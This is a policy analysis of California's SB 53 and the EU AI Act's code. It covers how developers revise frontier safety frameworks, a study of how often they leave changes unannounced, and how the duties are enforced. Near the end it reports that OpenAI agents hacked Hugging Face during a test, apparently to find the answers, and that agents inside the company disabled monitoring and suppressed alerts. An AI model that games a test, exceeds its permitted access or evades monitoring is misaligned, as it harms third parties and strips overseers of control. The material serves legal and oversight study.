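SB 53 does not say whether several small edits can together count as one material modification. It refers to "a material modification" in the singular and sets no period over which to count edits. The sensible approach would be to compare each new version with the last one the developer justified, rather than with the one immediately before it, so that a company could not avoid the duty by dividing a large change into small ones. A court could adopt this approach under the act's instruction to construe it liberally, especially if internal messages showed that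 the company had planned the series of edits. It would be harder for a court to treat unrelated edits, made months apart by different teams, as one modification.

Companies revise their frameworks often enough for the choice of reading to matter. Anthropic issued four new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between April and July 2026. The first left 56 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one. SB 53's revision duty does not apply to that policy, which is voluntary, but a developer could revise a filed framework at the same pace. Each such version would need a justification under the single-commitment reading, while perhaps none would under the narrow reading.

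Splitting a change into smaller updates helps a company less in Europe, where every update, however small, needs its own changelog. The AI Office would receive more notices but would still have to work out their combined effect itself.

### Changes made in another document

A developer can also change what its framework means without editing the text. For example, if the filed framework promises to protect model weights "as described in our security standard", the company can weaken that promise by weakening the standard.

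SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols, which need not all be in one file. If the filed text depends on a separate security standard to say what the company will do, the standard is arguably part of the framework, and weakening it is a modification even if the filed text stays the same. The company could argue that only the filed text counts as its framework. But without the standard, the framework might not describe the company's approach to securing model weights at all, and that is one of the ten required topics.

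A developer does not have to disclose changes that others make to a document its framework only mentions in passing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, cites the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. If NIST revised that document, OpenAI would not have modified its own framework, and the disclosure duty applies only when the developer "makes" the change.

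The developer's voluntary policy falls between these cases. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as applying the relevant parts of it for legal purposes. If OpenAI loosened a threshold in the Preparedness Framework alone, the text of the filed Frontier Governance Framework would not change, and OpenAI would still have to follow it. Staff who worked to the looser threshold would put the company in breach of the filed framework, which is a more serious problem than a missing justification. If the filed framework incorporated the threshold by reference, the change would apply there too, and OpenAI should then justify it.

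Anthropic has handled this by updating both its Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company designated the first as its framework for SB 53 and kept the second as a voluntary policy. It revised the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026, then updated the compliance framework's threshold for automated research to match 16 days later and recorded the change in that framework's changelog.

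The EU Code's requirements depend less on where the change appears. A signatory that weakened a security standard cited in its framework might have no framework update to report. But if the change materially undermined the framework's adequacy, the signatory would have to reassess the framework. If the change undermined the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the signatory would also have to update its report on that model and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

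## What a published reason tells the reader

Neither the justification SB 53 requires nor the changelog the EU Code requires has to list every commitment a company changed, so a reader can learn why a framework was revised without learning what the company had previously promised.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The paper argues that without changelogs and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework to new evidence or just lowered its standards.

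### One edit, four accounts

Suppose a framework says: "Before every release, an outside laboratory will test whether our model helps novices make a dangerous virus, and we will publish the results." The developer replaces this with "Before major releases, we will test whether our model helps novices make a dangerous virus, and we will publish the results within 30 days." The edit weakens the commitment by dropping the outside laboratory and exempting minor releases, but strengthens it by adding a deadline. The table shows four ways the developer could explain the edit.

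| Type of account | What the developer might publish | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "We have streamlined biological testing so that results reach the public sooner." | A reason, and a hint of the new deadline |
| General changelog | "Revised biological testing procedures in section 3." | Where to look, but not what changed or in which direction |
| Enumeration | "Tests now cover major releases only (weaker). Our own staff replace the outside laboratory (weaker). Results are due within 30 days (tighter)." | Every change and its direction, but no reason |
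| Redline | The old sentence with deletions struck through and additions underlined | Every altered word, but no reason and no guide to which words matter |

The justification in the table is true, and publishing it with the new text would probably satisfy SB 53. But it covers only the change that makes the company look better, and a reader who had not saved the old version would not know that there had been an outside laboratory. The ban on misleading statements might apply to a justification this selective, though the company could reply that it had published the new text in full.

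Changelogs vary more than the table suggests. They can be detailed enough to amount to an enumeration, or so vague that they add little to a bare notice that something has changed. The EU Code calls for a changelog of "how and why" the framework changed, but Zhu thinks a line naming a general area of change would be enough.

### How *Silent Revision* counts changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much a reader could learn about revisions from developers' own accounts of them. Zhu tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Only seven developers had issued more than one labeled version, with 19 revisions in total: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Five revisions, all by Anthropic, came with a redline, six with an itemised changelog, and four with a narrative account such as an announcement post.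 The remaining four, all by xAI, came with no account of the changes.

Zhu compared the old and new versions commitment by commitment for twelve of these revisions. The resulting dataset has 710 rows. Each row covers one commitment in one pair of versions, so a commitment that remains through several revisions appears in several rows.

For each commitment, the coders decided whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added it. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. These decisions depended heavily on wording. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice such as "we test" rank highest, followed by "aim to", then "may", then "recommend". Cutting an item from a list that begins with "including" also counts as a material change.

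A commitment that is weakened in one respect and tightened in another counts as weakened. Under that rule, the invented edit above would be a weakening, despite its new deadline. A coder could instead split the sentence into a testing commitment that weakened and a publishing commitment that tightened. The study's totals depend on many such choices.

The coders then classified each change by what someone would learn from reading only the developer's account. A change was *announced* if that reader would learn that this particular commitment had changed in this direction. It was *partially announced* if the account identified the commitment or its general area but not the direction or substance of the change, and *silent* if the account identified neither the commitment nor its general area.

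The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. It has two forms, because partial announcements could count either way. If M is the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, then:

Strict rate = (P + S) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, made 32 material changes. DeepMind announced eight of them, partially announced 11 and was silent on 13. The strict rate is (11 + 13) / 32, or 75%, and the lenient rate is 13 / 32, or 41%. The loosened threshold for AI research is one of the 11 partially announced changes. DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, so a reader would know that the definitions had changed but would be unlikely to guess that DeepMind had removed the only number from one of them.

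### What developers left out

The table gives Zhu's results for the eight traced revisions that came with an account. The rate is undefined for xAI's four.

| New version | Published | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
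| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 2026 | February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
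| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

A reader who relied on the developers' accounts would have learned clearly about roughly a third of the changes, seen hints of another third, and learned nothing about the rest. The result depends partly on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

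Longer accounts were not noticeably better at identifying changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. It still left 58 of 86 changes unidentified on the strict reading, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 took 358 words and left the smallest share of changes unidentified of the eight. Itemised accounts did slightly better than narrative ones, leaving 61% of changes unidentified compared with 70%, but with only eight revisions that difference could easily be chance.

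A company can disclose an unwelcome change in one plain line. In its changelog for version 2, Meta reported that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI listed twelve items in its changelog for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, but none mentioned what had happened to an earlier commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The only remaining clause on third-party evaluation left it to OpenAI's discretion.

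Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share would be 70% without the changes that moved in both directions. Neither figure shows that frameworks became weaker overall, because both leave out the 173 commitments that developers added. Meta's revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments and added 57.

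Developers were also more likely to leave weakenings unidentified than tightenings on the strict reading, at 70% (130 of 187) compared with 52% (28 of 54). Much of that gap comes from DeepMind's version 3.1, whose changelog identified eight of ten tightenings but none of six weakenings. Without that revision, the figures are 69% for weakenings and 59% for tightenings. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% against 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as that of a tightening, but less likely to make clear that they had weakened anything.

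Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe the new measures they have worked on.

### How far to trust the coding

Zhu and Claude models did all the coding. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made two of the eight revisions in the table. Zhu used one Claude model for the first pass, then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Three repeat runs differed from the checked codes on 249 rows in total, so Zhu re-examined those rows, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements.

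Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu compared their codes with the final ones using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and both scored 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as the minimum even for tentative conclusions.

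Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects only the strict rate. But the lenient rate changed more when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows. It fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because dozens of changes moved from silent to partially announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers fail to identify most of their changes clearly is therefore more secure than the finding that they don't mention 30% of them at all.

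Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules and held the hypothesis. However, most of the corrections went against that hypothesis, and on the 50-row sample the two other models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. Having an independent human repeat part of the work would still help, and Zhu has released the materials to do this. A comparison with another industry would also help, since nobody knows whether 64% is unusual for corporate policies of this kind.

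### Before and after 1 January 2026

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the three earlier revisions that came with an account, developers left 60% of changes unidentified on the strict reading (92 of 153), compared with 67% in the five later ones (160 of 239). The weakening share, which covers all twelve revisions, fell from 78% to 72%. Neither difference is much evidence about SB 53, though a critic of the law could cite the rise in unidentified changes and a supporter could cite the fall in weakening.

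The groups are small and contain different companies. Zhu explicitly draws no causal conclusion because there are only "three pairs a side", though the study's own counts are three and five. Only Anthropic and DeepMind have an accounted revision in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

SB 53 probably did not require companies to justify some of the later revisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, may never have trained a model large enough for the act to cover. Naver's figures are also less reliable, because its 2024 framework is public only as a summary page, which makes some old commitments look new.

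Anthropic and Naver together account for 110 of the 239 later changes. Excluding them hardly affects the silence rate after the date, which becomes 66%, but it lowers the later weakening share from 72% to 57% (50 of 87). The weakening share therefore depends too much on which companies are included to measure the effect of a law.

The silent revision rate is also a poor test of compliance. A developer could write an honest justification that identifies none of the changed commitments, which would give it a strict rate of 100% even though it might have broken no law. The date also doesn't cleanly separate the periods before and after legal duties began, because the AI Act's duties had already begun in August 2025 and any changelogs that developers sent to the AI Office are not public.

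The explanations companies give for changing the frameworks they actually file would be more informative. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework contains a public changelog, which Zhu reproduces. On 2 March 2026 the company revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". On 8 June it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Each entry identifies what changed and gives a reason, which is arguably all that SB 53 requires. But a reader can't tell from either entry whether the revision made the framework stricter or looser. Zhu could not trace these revisions because the earlier versions had been withdrawn.

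### xAI's revision of June 2026

Zhu found no account of any of xAI's four revisions. Three of them came before SB 53 took effect. The fourth, dated 30 June 2026, was the largest, with 44 material changes: 24 weakenings, ten tightenings and ten additions. Shortly afterward the company renamed itself SpaceXAI, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

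The previous version, dated 30 December (xAI, 2025), set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The new version (xAI, 2026) contains neither number. The company will proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", after allowing an unspecified safety margin. It also removed the names of benchmarks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and now says that it "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks to measure dangerous weapons capabilities.

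Other parts of the framework became more demanding. xAI now commits to a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year and has added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Its security goal now covers state-sponsored attackers, whereas in the December version it promised only enough security to stop a "motivated non-state actor".

The June document contains no changelog, version history or justification, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. A week before the revision, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page said the company published its framework "to keep the community informed" but gave no account of past changes. The company may have posted an explanation later, but if so, it was not conspicuous.

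SB 53 probably required xAI to publish a justification for the change. xAI stated in the December version that the framework complied with the act, which suggests that it considered itself covered. The change would be material even on the narrowest reading of "material", because xAI replaced its whole method of deciding which risks to accept. If the June document is now xAI's filed framework, the justification was due by 30 July.

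xAI does have a possible answer. The June document cites the EU Code and no longer mentions SB 53, so the company could say that it wrote the new version for Europe and that the December version is still its framework in California. That would excuse the missing justification, but xAI would then have to keep the December text on its website and go on meeting both numerical limits. The argument is also awkward because the two documents have the same title and the newer one reads like a replacement. As a signatory of the EU Code's safety chapter, xAI should have sent the AI Office a changelog, which the public would not see.

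xAI could have given a respectable reason for dropping the MASK limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had objected that MASK tests whether models lie when instructed to, which has little to do with whether they pursue goals of their own. It added that a 50% limit would be far too lax even if the test were relevant. If xAI had said it agreed, readers would have wanted to know what replaced the limit, and a list of changes would have shown that no other number did. xAI was equally quiet about its improvements, so carelessness explains its silence at least as well as concealment does.

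### Should developers have to list their changes?

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty. Developers would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers could check against the text. Under this rule, xAI's June revision would have needed 44 entries.

Writing the entries would take effort, and few people would read all 86 that Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed. But the company's staff made those edits and should know what they were, and Zhu traced twelve revisions from outside, working alone with AI assistance. Developers could make a long list easier to use by grouping the entries by section and putting the weakenings at the top. Sorted this way, the 392 changes in the eight accounted revisions fall into 170 groups.

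Legal review would probably cost more than compiling the list. A company that labels its own change "weaker" gives its critics something to quote, so its lawyers would be tempted to call the change a clarification. Zhu's reliability results are mildly encouraging. The coders agreed well on which changes were material and what had happened to each commitment. They disagreed about what developers had announced, but that question would hardly arise if developers had to list everything. However, the coders were closely related models applying one set of rules, and they weren't labeling changes on a company's behalf. A regulator would need to publish similar rules and be able to challenge a company's labels.

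A redline does not seem to satisfy the duty as "mechanically" as Zhu suggests. Anthropic's redline of the changes from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy marked 15 passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up the five material changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic's two written summaries of the revision left two of those five unidentified, so the redline did add information. But Zhu's proposal requires a direction, and nothing Anthropic published gave one for those two changes. A redline of a complete rewrite such as version 3.0 would be far harder to use, because the markings would cover most of the document. Zhu acknowledges that a developer could comply in form only, by marking every edit and flagging none of the important ones.

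It would be better to require both. The list would direct readers to the changes that matter, and the redline would let them check whether the company had left anything out. Software can produce a redline in seconds, so including one would add almost no work.

A more modest rule would require developers to keep every old version of their frameworks online. Anyone could then produce a redline. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. This rule would leave interpretation to volunteers, but its cost seems too low to be a serious objection. In Europe, the AI Office receives every framework update from signatories, so it could compile its own lists of changes without a new law.

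None of these measures would deal with a company that reinterprets its framework without editing it, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

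## Who enforces the duties and what a breach costs

Only California's Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, can sue a developer for civil penalties over a reinterpretation like OpenAI's or any other breach of SB 53. In Europe, the AI Office investigates and the Commission can impose fines.

### The penalty in California

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty section, which covers four failures by a large frontier developer:

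- failing to publish, or send to the state, a compliant version of a document the act requires
- making a misleading statement that the act prohibits
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

The maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation. The amount depends on the violation's severity, but the statute provides no scale for severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at ten million dollars, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied against it.

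The first failure on the list covers a missing framework, a missing transparency report and probably a missing justification. The list does not mention the annual review, so a company that skipped it would risk a penalty only if it had promised the review in its own framework.

SB 53's penalty section applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties under the act, but it sets no penalty for breaking them.

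The Attorney General doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness to show that a company broke its framework, though an honest mistake would presumably lower the penalty. The penalty section doesn't mention court orders, so the Attorney General would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law to make a company follow its framework. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows a court to order a company to stop them.

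Members of the public cannot sue under SB 53, as the National Law Review summary notes, but they may be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. California courts have sometimes let people who lost money use that law to sue over breaches of statutes they couldn't enforce directly. SB 53 reserves only its own penalty to the Attorney General and preserves remedies under other laws. But a plaintiff would have to show that the breach cost them money, which would be difficult if the breach was a skipped safety test.

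### How many violations one broken promise makes

Suppose a developer promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help people develop biological weapons, then releases three models without the test. SB 53 doesn't define "violation", so the maximum penalty depends on how many violations a court counts.

The company could argue that it committed only one violation, because the statute penalises a failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and the company has only one framework. That reading would oddly allow a company that had broken one commitment to break all the others without increasing its maximum penalty.

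Counting three violations seems more natural, since the company promised a test for each model and skipped it three times. It would then face a penalty of up to $3 million. If each model's transparency report also implied that the test had taken place, those would be three more violations, because the act lists misleading statements separately. The maximum penalty would then be $6 million.

The Attorney General might also seek a penalty for each day the untested models stayed on the market. Nolan reported that penalties could depend on how long a company failed to comply, but severity is the only factor mentioned in the statute. Legislators usually specify daily penalties when they want them, so a court is more likely to consider the length of a breach when judging its severity.

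Some commitments apply to the whole company rather than to individual models. If a developer promises to keep its model weights on a secure network and leaves that network open for a week, five models may be exposed, but the company has broken only one commitment. The best rule is probably to count violations according to what the company promised, with one per release for a commitment about each release and one in total for a commitment about the whole company. Under that rule, however, companies could reduce their liability by promising to "maintain a testing program" instead of promising to test every model.

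No court has yet had to decide how to count violations of these transparency laws. California courts have no single formula for counting violations of the Unfair Competition Law either. They have counted by victim in some cases and by misleading communication in others.

### How the state finds out

SB 53 doesn't assign any agency to check whether developers follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

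The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports but cannot fine or sue anyone. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

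From January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports. Both must be anonymised, so they may show how many problems there were but not which companies had them.

Whistleblowers are probably the best source of evidence about what happens inside a company. SB 53 protects an employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the developer has violated the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. For example, an engineer who saw the company skip a promised test could report it even if the model turned out to be harmless.

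The protection is narrow in other ways. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most other staff. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list journalists or watchdog groups among those to whom an employee may safely disclose a breach.

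Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that if a company retaliates, the employee can sue it and recover legal fees. The employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

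### The AI Office's powers and Europe's fines

European regulators have had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider. If these don't settle whether the provider has complied, the Office can evaluate the model through an API or with access to the source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no comparable power to take a model off the market.

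Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, so it would apply to most leading developers. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million euros, several hundred times a single maximum penalty under SB 53.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, withholding information, giving a misleading answer to a formal request, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a required measure. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which California's Attorney General does not have to prove when a developer violates its own framework.

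Signing the EU Code can reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made under a code of practice. A signatory that had kept most of its commitments would have a good argument for leniency. The article does not specify whether broken commitments can increase a fine.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some software for screening job applicants. They do not appear to have changed the fines or the timetable for general-purpose models, which gives models already on the market in August 2025 two extra years to comply. The extra time is of limited use to leading developers because they replace their models every few months, and each new model must comply from its release.

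The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model yet. That is unsurprising after four months, because it must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it can impose a fine. The AI Office could already be asking companies for information without announcing it. It also runs a confidential online channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on a provider's model can complain to it about that provider.

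### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any action on the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first public allegation under SB 53. The argument over the wording of OpenAI's framework therefore remains unresolved.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI considered the disputed safeguards necessary only if the model had it. According to Nolan, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI answered that the model had not shown the ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

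OpenAI later made the Frontier Governance Framework its framework under SB 53, but that would not excuse an earlier breach, because a company has to follow the framework in force when it acts. If the Attorney General brought this case, the court would have to interpret the February text.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability, apparently to find the answers to the test. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part in an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Attorneys general from 15 other states asserted in a letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), that the company discovered it was responsible only after Hugging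 Face had detected the attack and gone to the FBI.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the hacks fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original, broader bill.

The definitions in AGORA's copy of the act suggest why the attack didn't count as a critical safety incident, which must fall into one of four categories. Two categories, interference with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of casualties or damage. Hugging Face reported that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious but far below that threshold.

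The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behavior during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion arguably did not apply to OpenAI's test, which was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would still need evidence of deception, and escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deceptive.

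A later discovery fits the fourth category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an early October report by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If they did this deceptively, outside a test, and in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days. Such reports are confidential, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

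The narrow definitions were partly deliberate. According to the State Assembly analysis, legislators limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie study of the law, want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026.

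This gap affects the duty to report incidents, but not the duty to follow a framework. If OpenAI's framework committed it to isolating dangerous tests, for example, OpenAI had to do so whether or not the attack was reportable.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. It was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported that Bonta was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentioned reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

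On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

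Neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions a claim under SB 53 alongside those for unfair competition and public nuisance. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices.

The older laws offer Bonta several advantages. The state can seek restitution, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and a court order requiring the company to change its practices. It can also challenge misleading statements about safety in general, not just those about catastrophic risk. But the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

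The nuisance claim also lets the state argue that OpenAI's testing was too dangerous, regardless of what its framework promised. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes Bonta telling companies not to "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". SB 53 has no such rule, so the suit might do more than SB 53 to establish how careful a developer has to be, although the standard would come from a court's judgment about one company's conduct.

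### Proving a breach

The difficulty of proving a breach of SB 53 depends on whether the evidence is on the company's website or inside the company.

| Breach | What the Attorney General must show | Are public documents enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | The law covers the company, and its website has no framework | Usually |
| No justification | The company made a material change and published no reason within 30 days | Often, if someone kept the old version |
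| Misleading justification | The explanation was materially misleading, and not both made in good faith and reasonable | Only if it contradicts the text |
| Conduct contrary to the framework | What the company promised, and that it did something else | Sometimes |

A missing framework is the simplest case. The company might deny that the law covers it, and its training compute and revenue may not be public, but this would be a weak defence for a well-known developer.

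To prove that a justification is missing, an investigator needs both versions of the framework, which are easy to get when outsiders have saved copies, as with xAI's June 2026 revision. The company could still argue that the change was not material, or dispute when the 30 days began. That period runs from when the company made the change, which may be earlier or later than the date printed on the new version, but internal approval records would settle the question.

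A misleading justification for a change is harder to prove than a false description of the change. Suppose a company says it dropped a test because the test had become unreliable, but the real reason was that testing would have delayed a launch. The public text would be the same either way, so the Attorney General would need messages or testimony from the people who made the decision to show that the explanation was false. If the company instead says it strengthened a safeguard that it deleted, anyone can see that the statement is false by comparing the two versions of the framework.

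Whether outsiders can detect conduct that contradicts the framework depends mostly on the type of commitment. They can check whether a company published test results by its promised deadline, but not whether a safety committee met before a launch or whether staff monitored a model that only the company uses. Transparency reports can help. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project got most of the facts it needed from OpenAI's own safety report, and the argument was mainly over what the framework meant. A company that left an awkward fact out of such a report would be harder to catch, but might also be making a misleading statement.

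The AI Office can obtain most of this evidence more easily, because signatories have to send it their unredacted frameworks, changelogs and model reports. If it doubts a company's stated reason for a change, it can formally request the internal records, and it can fine the company for a misleading answer alone. It is harder for the Office to show that a company's judgment about acceptable risk was wrong, since the records alone may not reveal this.

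## How revisions have followed legal deadlines

Seven developers have published new safety frameworks or revised old ones since the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, though no developer is known to have paid a penalty over its framework. The law may have caused some of these changes, but others would probably have happened anyway, because developers were revising their frameworks before any law required it.

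Four signs would suggest that a law caused a revision: it came out close to a legal deadline, it repeats the law's wording, the developer cited the law as the reason, or nothing else explains the change.

A nearby deadline is the weakest of these signs. The most important dates are 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began, 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and 2 August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act. Between 1 August 2025 and 31 July 2026, about a third of days were within 30 days of one of these dates. Zhu lists 18 framework versions from that year, including documents written for legal compliance. Six came out within 30 days of one of the dates, about as many as chance alone would produce.

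Wording borrowed from a law is better evidence that the law influenced a revision than timing is, especially if the developer previously used different terms. The developer's stated reason for the revision is usually better still, although a developer may cite a law to excuse a change it wanted to make anyway.

The table grades each revision on all four signs together. Legal dates are in italics.

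| Date | Version or legal date | Evidence of a legal cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2 August 2025* | *AI Act duties begin* | | |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Close to a deadline, but no legal wording, and an update was already overdue | Weak |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added a risk that the EU Code lists, but DeepMind gave other reasons | Moderate |
| *29 September 2025* | *Newsom signs SB 53* | | |
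| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework 1 | Anthropic designated it as its SB 53 framework | Strong |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Statutory terms, a statement of compliance and a deadline two days away | Strong |
| *1 January 2026* | *SB 53 takes effect* | | |
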